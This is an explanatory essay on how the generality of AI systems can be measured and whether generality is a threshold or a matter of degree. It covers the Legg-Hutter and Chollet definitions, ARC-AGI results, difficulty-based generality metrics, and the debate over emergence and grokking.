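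Failure on tasks far outside the training range is weak evidence that a network has only memorized. In the attention example, if every x and y becomes ten times larger, the slope is still 2, but one step with a learning rate of 0.2 now moves the estimate from 0 to 100, and each further step makes the error larger. The layer is still running gradient descent exactly, but its step size suits only smaller inputs. A tester should therefore check whether the network fails in the way a known algorithm would. Von Oswald and colleagues did this by changing the scale of the inputs and found that the trained layer's error still matched that of gradient descent.

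Permuted labels rule out a different shortcut. If a picture of a shoe always has the label "shoe", a network can answer without learning anything from the examples, so Kirsch and colleagues reassigned the labels in every task. But the network had practised with scrambled inputs and reassigned labels, so a new permutation was a kind of change it had seen before. The change from digits to clothing was a stronger test. Even there, the network depended on a fixed input and output size and had only about a hundred examples, while ordinary learning algorithms often process millions.

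Longer runs are most informative for learned optimizers. VeLO's failures near 200,000 steps suggested that its procedure was fitted to the length of its training runs. The newer optimizer went from 160 steps to 250,000, which is good evidence that this limit isn't inherent in learned optimizers. But its strength may lie in how it uses gradients, which supply new information about the task at every step. A researcher could separate the learned procedure's contribution from that of the gradients by comparing the optimizer with hand-designed rules that receive the same gradient history.

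The hardest possibility to exclude is that the network stores several whole algorithms and selects among them. A transformer with one procedure for fitting lines and another for classifying pictures would pass every test above within each class of task. A better test would combine two familiar classes, for example by using a classification rule to decide which inputs a line applies to. A stored procedure for either class alone would fail on part of the data.

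All these tests require a list of the training tasks. Raventós and colleagues point out that it isn't clear how to divide a large language model's training text into tasks, so one can't count them and place the model above or below a threshold. A tester can still invent a rule, give the model examples with arbitrary labels, and compare its answers with those of several known learning algorithms as the number of examples grows.

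## How can generality be measured?

Comparing a network with one learning algorithm at a time doesn't give a number for ranking a planner, a language model and a person by generality. Researchers have proposed several such numbers but disagree about what to count.

### Reward summed over every environment

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, recounts that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter boiled down some 70 definitions of intelligence to an ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Hutter, whose problem-solving algorithm appeared earlier, also turned this idea into a formula in 2007. An agent's score is

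Υ = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a program can simulate. V(μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that simulates it. Environments with lower K(μ) count for more.

The table shows a simplified version with four environments. The specialist gets full reward in the first environment and none in the others, while the all-rounder gets half the reward in all four. The weights depend on the programming language used to measure the length of each environment's program. In the second language, the program for the fourth environment is short and the program for the first is long.

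| Environment | Weight, first language | Weight, second language | Specialist's reward | All-rounder's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the first language, both agents score 0.5. The total therefore mixes breadth with strength, since a narrow agent can make up for failing in most environments by doing very well in a heavily weighted one.

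In the second language, the all-rounder still scores 0.5, but the specialist drops to 0.125. Legg and Hutter's measure always requires choosing a language, called the reference machine. Any general-purpose language can simulate any other, so the shortest program's length differs between two languages by at most the size of an interpreter. But if the interpreter takes 100 bits, a weight can change by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30.

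Nobody can compute the score exactly, because that would require knowing which programs eventually stop. The formula is useful mainly as a precise statement of an ideal.

### How efficiently a system acquires skill

Chollet objects to scores of this kind because developers can make a system as good as they like at a chosen task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data, and the result reveals little about how it would handle another task. We can infer that a person who plays chess well is good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess, but we can't infer this about a program whose developers wrote the chess knowledge into it.

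Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. In simplified form, a system's credit for a task is

generalization difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

where generalization difficulty is roughly how far the task goes beyond what the system has already met. If two systems reach the same skill, and one needed a tenth as much information from its makers and its practice, it scores ten times as high. The full definition measures all these quantities in algorithmic information, so it is no more computable than Legg and Hutter's.

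Chollet's practical substitute is a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after an unstated transformation, and the solver must apply the same transformation to a new grid. To control for prior knowledge, the puzzles rely only on ideas that people are thought to have from birth or early childhood, such as objects and counting. To control for experience, each puzzle has its own transformation and only a few examples.

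### Where the ARC-AGI benchmarks stand

ARC now has two successors. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grid format with harder puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of the small games with undisclosed rules that some agents had learned to play almost perfectly. In these games, an agent's experience can be measured by counting its actions. Its score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people, so an agent that finishes a level by trying everything scores badly.

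Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve every game, while the best AI systems in March 2026 scored below 1%. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmarks. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9%.

That figure depends on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two set-ups. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, an adapter for the provider's own features also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. The September scores in the table come from ARC Prize, and the rest come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*.

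| Model | Reported | Standard set-up | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

GPT-6 Astra scored above 96% with the adapter at every level of reasoning effort, including none, but between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard set-up. This suggests that much of the standard score measures how well a model keeps notes, which may or may not be part of generality.

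ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI. It tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who finished each level as the human baseline. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. In Chollet's terms, it needed less experience of each game than people did.

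Prior knowledge, the other term in the denominator, is much harder to account for. ARC Prize counts actions inside a game but does not adjust for the text and practice used to train the model beforehand, which Chollet says developers can use to give a model skill. The score also leaves out computation, and the 99.9% run cost about $19,000. The result shows that GPT-6 Astra learns the rules of a new game quickly, but not how much prior knowledge it needed to do so.

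Competition entries run offline on limited hardware, which limits their computation but not their knowledge. The best one solved 91.25% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in 2026, up from 24.03% the year before, and the best ARC-AGI-3 entry scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 and 75.56 on the two public leaderboards. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, its agents test guesses about the rules with short runs of actions, then save the confirmed rules, the rejected guesses and any reusable scripts in files. The entry did not train on the test games, but it was built on a language model with 176 billion parameters, and Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices. By Chollet's accounting, at least some of those choices are knowledge that a person supplied.

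At the other end, Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. It could conceivably be the more intelligent system by Chollet's definition if it needed far less prior knowledge and experience for each puzzle it solved, but raw scores don't measure that.

It is also unclear how far success on ARC carries over to other work. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compared models' ARC scores with their standing on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer, and found that the model that did better on one often didn't do better on the other. That comparison predates the models above. ARC Prize doesn't think GPT-6 Astra has human-level general intelligence, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that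 require new ideas, in early 2027.

### Success as a function of difficulty

Neither approach separates how broad a system is from how strong it is. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) uses task difficulty to separate the two. Every agent has limited resources, so none can succeed at everything. The paper therefore defines a fully general agent as one that solves every task up to some level of difficulty, however low. A simple assistant that can do all easy tasks but no hard ones would be fully general but not very capable.

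The calculation starts with a curve. For each difficulty h, ψ(h) is the share of items of that difficulty that the agent gets right. Three quantities follow from it:

- Capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve, ∫ψ(h) dh.
- M is the same area weighted by difficulty, ∫h × ψ(h) dh, which is larger when the successes lie further to the right.
- Spread is √(2M − Ψ²), and generality is 1/spread.

The formula for spread gives zero for an agent that solves every task up to difficulty C and none beyond it. The agent's capability Ψ is C and M is C²/2, so 2M − Ψ² is zero. Any other curve with the same area includes some successes at difficulties above C, which makes M larger and the spread positive.

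Take items with difficulties from 0 to 10 and three agents with the same capability.

| Agent | Capability | M | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to 5, nothing above | 5 | 12.5 | √(25 − 25) = 0 | Infinite |
| Solves half the items at every level | 5 | 25 | √(50 − 25) = 5 | 0.2 |
| Solves nothing up to 5, everything above | 5 | 37.5 | √(75 − 25) ≈ 7.1 | 0.14 |

If each level had the same number of items, all three agents would also get the same average mark. To compare tests with different scales, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues use a normalized generality, which is 1 for the agent in the top row, 0 for the middle one and −1 for the bottom one.

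A curve over difficulty can measure breadth, even though it contains no information about kinds of task, because a specialist fails in whole areas, including on their easy items. If half the items at every level concern numbers and the other half concern shapes, an agent that can do only numbers produces the middle row. The method detects the gap without anyone dividing the items into domains beforehand.

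An agent that understands every kind of item but carelessly fails half of them at random produces the same row, with a score of 0.2. A low value therefore shows that success is uneven, but finding out whether the failures follow subject matter still requires looking at the individual items.

The measure applies to one agent at a time, unlike psychologists' *g* factor, which summarizes how strongly test scores correlate across a group. Adding many copies of one specialist program to a group can change *g* drastically, but it doesn't change any other agent's generality, provided the difficulty scale doesn't come from the group's results.

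High generality also makes an agent predictable. If a fully general agent solves a task, it solves all easier ones. If two agents are fully general, the more capable one solves every task the other solves.

### Mazes and letter series

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 496 people 23 mazes of a type that psychologists use to study problem solving. Each maze is a lattice with yellow dots, and the task is to find a route that collects as many dots as possible. Difficulty depended on features such as the maze's size and the number of steps, and ranged from 8.88 to 19.41.

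Mean normalized generality was fairly low, at 0.31. Sixty-six people (about 13%) scored below zero, meaning that they tended to fail on easier mazes and succeed on harder ones. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that some used a strategy that suits only certain mazes, such as heading greedily for the nearest dots or staying near the middle. With only 23 items per person, chance could also produce a negative score. Capability and normalized generality had a correlation of 0.03, so how far someone could get gives almost no indication of how evenly they succeeded. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that the two quantities are separate.

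The letter-series test compared how well 48 people and 12 programs could continue sequences of letters or fill in gaps. Its difficulty scale uses Levin's Kt, which adds the length in bits of a program to the logarithm of its running time and takes the lowest total over all programs that produce the answer. This total is the logarithm of 2^l(A) × T_A, the bound on Levin search, so an item's difficulty is roughly the logarithm of the time Levin search would need to solve it.

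The people had a mean normalized generality of 0.45, and here the more capable ones tended to be more general, with a correlation of 0.36. The programs varied much more:

| Program | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Six simple programs | Always give the same letter | Very low capability, mostly low generality |
| repdiff and alternate | Look for arithmetic progressions | High capability, less general than most people |
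| MagicHaskeller | Infers short programs from examples | Near the middle of the human range on both |

The two progression programs solved some hard series but missed easy ones that followed a different pattern. An average score would have made them look like strong all-round solvers. MagicHaskeller, which was not designed for letter series, had more even results. It is also the program in the table closest to a general-purpose search, but one case is weak evidence that the two are linked.

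In a test with simple learning environments, programs that learned by trial and error had about the same capability as the human participants but greater generality.

### A variant that penalizes success

Dhar and colleagues argue that language models should be evaluated on generality rather than intelligence. They first define generality as a model's average performance over a distribution of tasks, but point out that two models with the same average can behave very differently, since one may fail on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They then define generality as the reciprocal of the spread (1/spread) of the curve of performance against task difficulty, and say they are following Hernández-Orallo and colleagues.

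Their spread, however, is a different quantity:

S² = ∫(h − h̄)² × ψ(h) dh

Here h̄ is the average difficulty of the items the agent solves. The formula measures how far the difficulties of those items lie from this average. For an agent that solves every item up to difficulty C, the average is C/2 and the integral is C³/12.

With C = 5, S² is 125/12, or about 10.4, so the spread is 3.23 and the generality 0.31. With C = 10, S² is 1,000/12, or about 83.3, so the spread is 9.13 and the generality 0.11. The second agent solves everything the first does and much more, but by this measure it is about a third as general. The table adds two more agents.

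| Agent | Generality, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues | Generality, Dhar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to 5 | Infinite | 0.31 |
| Solves everything up to 10 | Infinite | 0.11 |
| Solves half the items up to 10 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Solves only items from 9 to 10 | 0.24 | 3.46 |

Under the variant, an agent that gets half of everything right would be rated less general if it got the other half right too, and the most general agent in the table fails at nearly everything. This contradicts Dhar and colleagues' own description, in which a small spread means that success is concentrated on easier tasks and then declines cleanly. Dividing by the area under the curve, as for an ordinary variance, doesn't fix the problem, because the agent that is perfect up to difficulty 10 would still have twice the spread of the one that is perfect up to 5.

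The original spread measures the width of the drop from success to failure, and the variant measures the width of the whole region of success. When the drop follows the cumulative curve of a bell-shaped distribution, the original spread equals that distribution's standard deviation, which may be why the two came to look alike. Dhar and colleagues' argument against relying on averages still holds, but the formula to use is the one in the 2021 paper.

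That paper's unnormalized measure scores the agent that solves only the hardest items slightly higher than the one that is right half the time (0.24 against 0.2), because an agent with few successes has little to spread across difficulty levels. Normalized generality corrects this, giving them −1 and 0 respectively.

### The difficulty scale and the choice of tasks

These calculations depend on where each item sits on the difficulty scale. Suppose one agent solves all items up to difficulty 4 and half of those from 4 to 6, while another solves all items up to 7 and half of those from 7 to 10. Each agent's spread is half the width of the range where it solves only half the items. The spreads are therefore 1 and 1.5, and the first agent is more general because its spread is smaller. Now suppose a tester keeps the items in the same order but rescales the difficulties, so that the first agent's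 range is four units wide and the second's is two. The spreads become 2 and 1, and the ranking reverses even though each agent has solved the same items as before.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found this effect in real data when they analysed 419 programs that classify iris flowers by petal and sepal size. They used two scales of difficulty. A flower was difficult on the first if its closest neighbours in the data belonged to other species, and on the second if a decision tree needed many questions to classify it.

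| | Neighbour scale | Decision-tree scale |
|---|---|---|
| Mean normalized generality | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Correlation with capability | −0.32 | 0.11 |
| Most capable program | A neural network | A linear discriminant |
| Most general program | A decision tree with Naive Bayes | A support vector machine |

Both scales are reasonable, and they disagree about which program is the most general and even about whether capability and generality go together.

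When no natural scale of difficulty exists, a tester can call an item difficult if most agents fail it. An agent's measured generality then depends again on which other agents took the test. Levin's Kt is a candidate for a universal scale. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, it can be computed in principle, but in practice only for small items. It also measures difficulty for a search that starts with no experience, so an item that takes Levin search a long time can be trivial for a system that has already learned the right subroutine.

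The test must also include some items that every agent can solve and some that every agent fails. A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 only puts a lower limit on GPT-6.2 Astra's capability, because the model's success rate never drops as the items get harder.

Measured generality also depends on the choice of items. The maze results describe how evenly people solve mazes, and a program that can do nothing else could achieve perfect generality on that test. Dhar and colleagues ask for a diverse and representative sample of tasks, updated as uses change, but somebody has to decide what the sample should represent. Legg and Hutter avoid that decision by including every environment, but nobody can compute the resulting sum.

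### Tables that earn full marks

The 72-row table and the path-finder give the same answers on the nine-cell maze, so they get the same capability and generality scores there. Legg and Hutter's sum is no better at separating them in principle. Very complicated environments and very distant rewards add almost nothing to the sum, so a large enough finite table of actions could score arbitrarily close to the best possible.

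Chollet's definition is the exception in principle, since it would count every stored answer against a table as prior knowledge. But the tester would have to know that the answers were there, and can't learn that from a score.

ARC Prize found search in one of its runs by reading files. GPT-6 Astra, in a set-up that let it write and run code, built tools for each game, including search algorithms. For a maze-like game with guards, it wrote a route-finder, then added a program for combat and another for moving patrols, and compared the programs' predictions with what happened on the screen.

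## Is generality a matter of degree or a threshold?

Under most numerical measures, generality is a matter of degree. Some writers think the kind that matters is all or nothing, and they base this on a fact about computers.

### One added instruction

A small programming language might work with whole numbers of any size. Its programs can add, subtract, copy and compare them. They can also repeat a block of instructions up to n times, with n fixed before the loop starts, and stop early if some check succeeds. Programs in this language can sort lists and find routes through mazes, and they all eventually stop.

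No program in this language can run every other program in it. Suppose one could. Then we could number all the programs and use it to write a program D that takes a number x, runs program x on the input x, and adds 1 to the result. D has a number, d. Given d as input, D would have to return one more than it returns, which is impossible.

Adding the instruction "repeat until the check succeeds" removes the obstacle. Some programs now never stop, and D runs forever on d. The language has become universal, or Turing-complete, so it can run any program written in any language. Further instructions can make programs shorter or faster, but they don't let the language compute anything new. The added instruction is a search without a limit, since it can try 0, 1, 2 and so on until a number passes the check.

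### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch thinks there is a similar universality in explanation. In an interview that Naval (2024) published as *The Deutsch Files II*, he starts from the universality of computation: aliens might have faster computers with more memory than ours, "but that's it". Deutsch regards this as a claim about physics, which could be wrong if quantum theory is. He says people don't understand the universality of explanation because they haven't understood the universality of computation. A Fourmilab review of his book gives the further claim that humans are universal explainers, able in principle to explain everything by conjecture and criticism or by building tools that help.

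The argument seems to need three premises:

- The brain is a computer, and nothing in nature can compute more than a universal computer can.
- Any explanation can be represented in a computer.
- People can invent and criticize explanations on any subject.

The argument depends mostly on its last premise. Being able to run any program doesn't make a computer able to find the right one. A laptop is a universal computer and can run a simulation based on Einstein's theory of gravity, but it can't come up with the theory.

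Deutsch also expects an explainer to do more than pursue goals other people set. He recalls a lecture about robots that learned to walk by simulated evolution. The robots found ways of walking their makers hadn't foreseen, but he realized they would do nothing else new unless a graduate student thought of it. By this standard, a search that accepts any goal would still fall short if someone always had to supply it.

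One objection, from the discussion of *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, is that only a machine with infinite memory is truly universal. People and AI systems are finite, so neither can be universal, and limited memory also limits which theories a mind can hold. A defender of the threshold view could reply that a design counts as universal if it would work with any amount of added memory, such as pen and paper. Generality would then still be a threshold, but only in terms of what a system could do with resources it doesn't have.

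### Ruthenis's discrete step

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, applies the idea to AI systems. *A case for the least forgiving take on alignment* argues that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between. The argument has four steps:

1. Some abilities are all or nothing, as Turing-completeness is.
2. There may be only one correct way to do some things. For example, a few simple requirements on reasoning under uncertainty lead to the rules of probability.
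3. People can model any mathematical object, and can replace many objects with a simpler one, as when they think of a mass of traders as a market. Their limited memory is only a limit of quantity.
4. The world is too big to fit in any agent's mind, so an agent needs such simplified models. It can't know in advance what rules the next one will follow, so it must be able to model anything.

Ruthenis concludes that any generally capable agent would have to be general in the same sense as humans. In the discussion below the essay, he divides this generality into a mechanism that can build a model of any new environment and an algorithm that can plan with any such model. The algorithm takes an objective as input every time it runs, so it is a general-purpose search in johnswentworth's sense. His example is someone who hears the rules of a new game and works out what matters in it without playing.

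Commenters object that the threshold for Turing-completeness is very low. Even Rule 110, a row of cells that switch on or off depending on their own state and their two neighbours', meets it. People have also combined universal computers with planning algorithms for decades without a comparable leap in results. Ruthenis answers that planning with self-made abstractions requires a special algorithm, which is all or nothing because Turing-completeness is. But a planner could accept every possible model and still plan badly with most of them, because Turing-completeness concerns only which models it can accept.

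Ruthenis thought that the language models of the time were below the threshold. On his account, they contain a huge number of problem-solving modules with blanks to fill in, from "learn the name of a variable" up to "do mathematical reasoning", but can't make new modules. He cited their lack of scientific breakthroughs as evidence. OpenAI's model has since solved open problems in mathematics, so either some models have crossed the threshold or filling in blanks can solve harder problems than he expected. Ruthenis allows for the second possibility, since he accepts that enough modules would in the limit amount to full generality, though getting there this way might be extremely inefficient. A system without the special algorithm could then do the same things less efficiently, which is a difference of degree.

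### The case for degrees

*Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) gives more weight to resources. It argues that unlimited generality is probably impossible with realistic resources, so real systems are general only to varying, limited degrees. Humans are more general than other animals, but probably not as general as a system could be. On this view, the useful question is how much a system can solve and how few resources it needs to do so.

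In the discussion of *Searching for Search*, one commenter expects a spectrum from pure heuristics to general-purpose search, with "searchy" things in the middle. As a model moves along this spectrum, its heuristics apply less well and it uses search for more things and in more ways, perhaps eventually for everything. Another participant asked what could be just short of general-purpose search. One candidate was a language model that learns an abstract model of chess and searches it for good moves. The language model does search, but only in chess, and the participant doubted that something missing so much should count as "just short".

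The economist Robin Hanson doubts that there is one central mechanism. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he argues that intelligence consists mainly of many tools, none of them fully general. He says most of the value of tools of any kind comes from the more specific ones, and he sees no reason why intelligence should be different. He also argues that innovation consists mostly of small steps. For example, the speed and efficiency of the best locomotives rose fairly smoothly from about 1800. On his reading of the research, even human language and culture came from several modest changes to the brain. He says evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains would influence him.

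Hanson used the same reasoning to predict that human-level AI was at least a century away, an estimate that now looks far too long. But fast progress can consist of many small steps, so this apparent error is only weak evidence against his view of intelligence.

### Two sets of labels

Published scales of generality disagree about where to draw lines. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, sort systems into two columns, narrow and general, and rate their performance on a separate scale. A general system reaches a given level of performance on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat generality as a matter of degree and define five levels:

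| Level | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | A set of closely related tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | Tasks in several domains that need different abilities |
| 4 | Most domains of human cognitive work |
| 5 | All of them |

The two schemes classify the early ChatGPT differently. Morris and colleagues classify it as general at the "emerging" level, meaning that it equals or somewhat outperforms an unskilled person at most tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put ChatGPT-3.5 at level 3, meaning that it doesn't cover most domains. The difference probably comes from the standard of success. A system that does 80 of 100 tasks as well as an unskilled person, but only 30 as well as a skilled one, covers most tasks by the first standard but not by the second. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't say how good a system has to be for a domain to count.

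The schemes also differ on narrower systems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put the Go program AlphaGo at level 1 and Waymo's self-driving cars at level 2, because driving combines several related tasks. Morris and colleagues class AlphaGo as narrow and would probably class a fully self-driving car the same way. They also class AlphaZero as narrow, but on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale it could be at level 2 if one counts its learning algorithm, or at level 1 if one counts each trained network.

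The line between narrow and general is therefore a convention. Morris and colleagues acknowledge this by leaving open what proportion of tasks a general system must master. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" category between their narrow and general ones. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) instead propose profiling a system by comparing it with a sample of adults separately on each of ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and problem solving. All these schemes classify systems by what they can do, so they can't show whether there is a threshold in how systems work.

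### How a metric can create a jump

The choice of metric can make a trained network seem to acquire an ability suddenly as it grows or trains for longer, so an apparent jump may not be evidence of a threshold. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) discusses language models adding four-digit numbers. The models seem to improve abruptly when testers count only answers that are exactly right, but more gradually when testers measure how far each answer is from the correct one.

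The reason is that every digit must be right for the whole answer to be right. If errors are independent, a small improvement per step has a large effect on long answers:

| Chance that each step is right | All 5 steps right | All 20 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 0.004% |
| 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

Someone who tests only 20-step plans would see almost no successes until the chance of success per step passed 80%, then a steep rise. A pass mark makes the jump even sharper. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a hidden score that rises smoothly with the logarithm of a model's size. If the benchmark reports only whether the score is above the pass mark, the result goes from 0 to 1 at a single point.

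Some jumps in performance remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at different stages of training on two collections of multiple-choice questions. Performance began to improve once the training loss fell below a certain value, even when the score was the probability a model gave to the correct answer. However, the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Sun and Wang re-analysed two sets of models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569, and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. The two results are compatible because models with different designs and training data may each improve suddenly at different sizes, and a trend fitted to thousands of them would smooth out the individual jumps.

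### Jumps inside networks

Even a real jump in performance doesn't show that the mechanism behind it appeared suddenly. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied small networks that learn to add numbers on a clock face, so that 9 + 5 on a 12-hour clock is 2. These networks first memorize their training examples and much later suddenly start to answer new ones, which is called grokking. Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm the networks learned, which turns addition into rotation around a circle. They found that it developed gradually while the networks still relied on memorized answers, and that training then removed the memorized part.

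Ruthenis compares the arrival of general intelligence to an extreme case of grokking, in which machinery that training has gradually built "snaps together". The experiment supports the gradual, hidden build-up but not a sudden final step in the mechanism, at least for this task.

Other mechanisms do appear quickly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined copies of small language models saved throughout training. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence that had occurred earlier in its input. The probability it assigned to the right answer stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. At the same point, some of its attention heads, which determine what earlier text the model uses, changed from spreading their attention almost evenly to picking out the relevant text.

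Baherwani and colleagues tested whether this change caused the improvement by transferring the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later copy to the earlier one. This gave the earlier copy most of the later one's ability. The evidence is strong because it comes from intervening in the network rather than from the shape of a curve. But the abilities were narrow ones, such as copying and completing patterns. The timing was also partly random. Ten models of the same size that differed only in their random starting weights learned the task at different times, and some of the smaller models never learned it.

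In a simpler experiment, a network had to learn 16 separate rules, each computing one output from three of 16 inputs. The average error fell in steps, and each step Baherwani and colleagues examined came from learning one rule. If a network learned thousands of abilities, each with a small jump, the average would look smooth. This fits Hanson's picture of many small tools. The task-diversity experiments also found a threshold, in the number of training tasks, but there the networks acquired a general method for fitting lines.

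It can also be hard to say when a mechanism is complete. Researchers first described induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the same text, as individual attention heads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that researchers later found them to be part of larger circuits spread across several layers. A general-purpose search might be similarly spread out, with some parts in place long before others.

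### A threshold in reach, degrees in cost

One reply to Ruthenis accepts part of each position, holding that universality is all or nothing but that a system becomes universal when gradual trends, such as the growing generality of its heuristics, pass some point. So a system's reach can have a threshold, while the effort needed to solve a given problem can still vary by degree on both sides of that threshold.

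For a hand-written search, crossing the threshold in reach may change nothing in practice. Suppose someone writes Levin search in the small language from the start of this section, with a limit of 10^12 steps. Adding the unlimited loop and removing the limit gives the search the full reach of Levin search. But a user who can run only 10^12 steps gets the same solutions as before.

It is unsettled whether the same would be true of a trained network. Ruthenis expects the effect to be delayed, because a new general mechanism would at first have few resources and the rest of the system would often override it. He points out that humans with modern brains lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years before they built civilizations. The possibility of a delay makes the claim hard to test, because seeing no change could mean either that the effect is delayed or that there was no threshold.

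The resources a search needs might also have a threshold. A commenter on *A case for the least forgiving take on alignment* suggests that the sum of a geometric series is a better model than an on-off switch. To apply this to search, suppose a system starts with ten techniques, and each technique, including the new ones, leads it to discover r more on average. If r is below 1, the total approaches 10/(1 − r), which is 20 for r = 0.5 and 100 for r = 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

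| r | After 20 rounds | After 500 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 190 | 990 | 1,000 |
| 1.01 | 232 | 145,000 | No limit |

In this model, r can rise gradually and still cross a threshold. Large gains come before the threshold, and systems on either side of it look much the same for a while. Deutsch says that simulated ecosystems keep improving and then stop, as one would expect if r were below 1.

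A tester could estimate r by giving a system unfamiliar problems and a fixed amount of computation, then counting how many of the techniques it discovers lead to others. The estimate may differ between fields, because new ideas are quicker to check and build on in mathematics than in biology. If r passed 1 at a different time in each field, every field would have a threshold, but the system's overall generality would still increase gradually.
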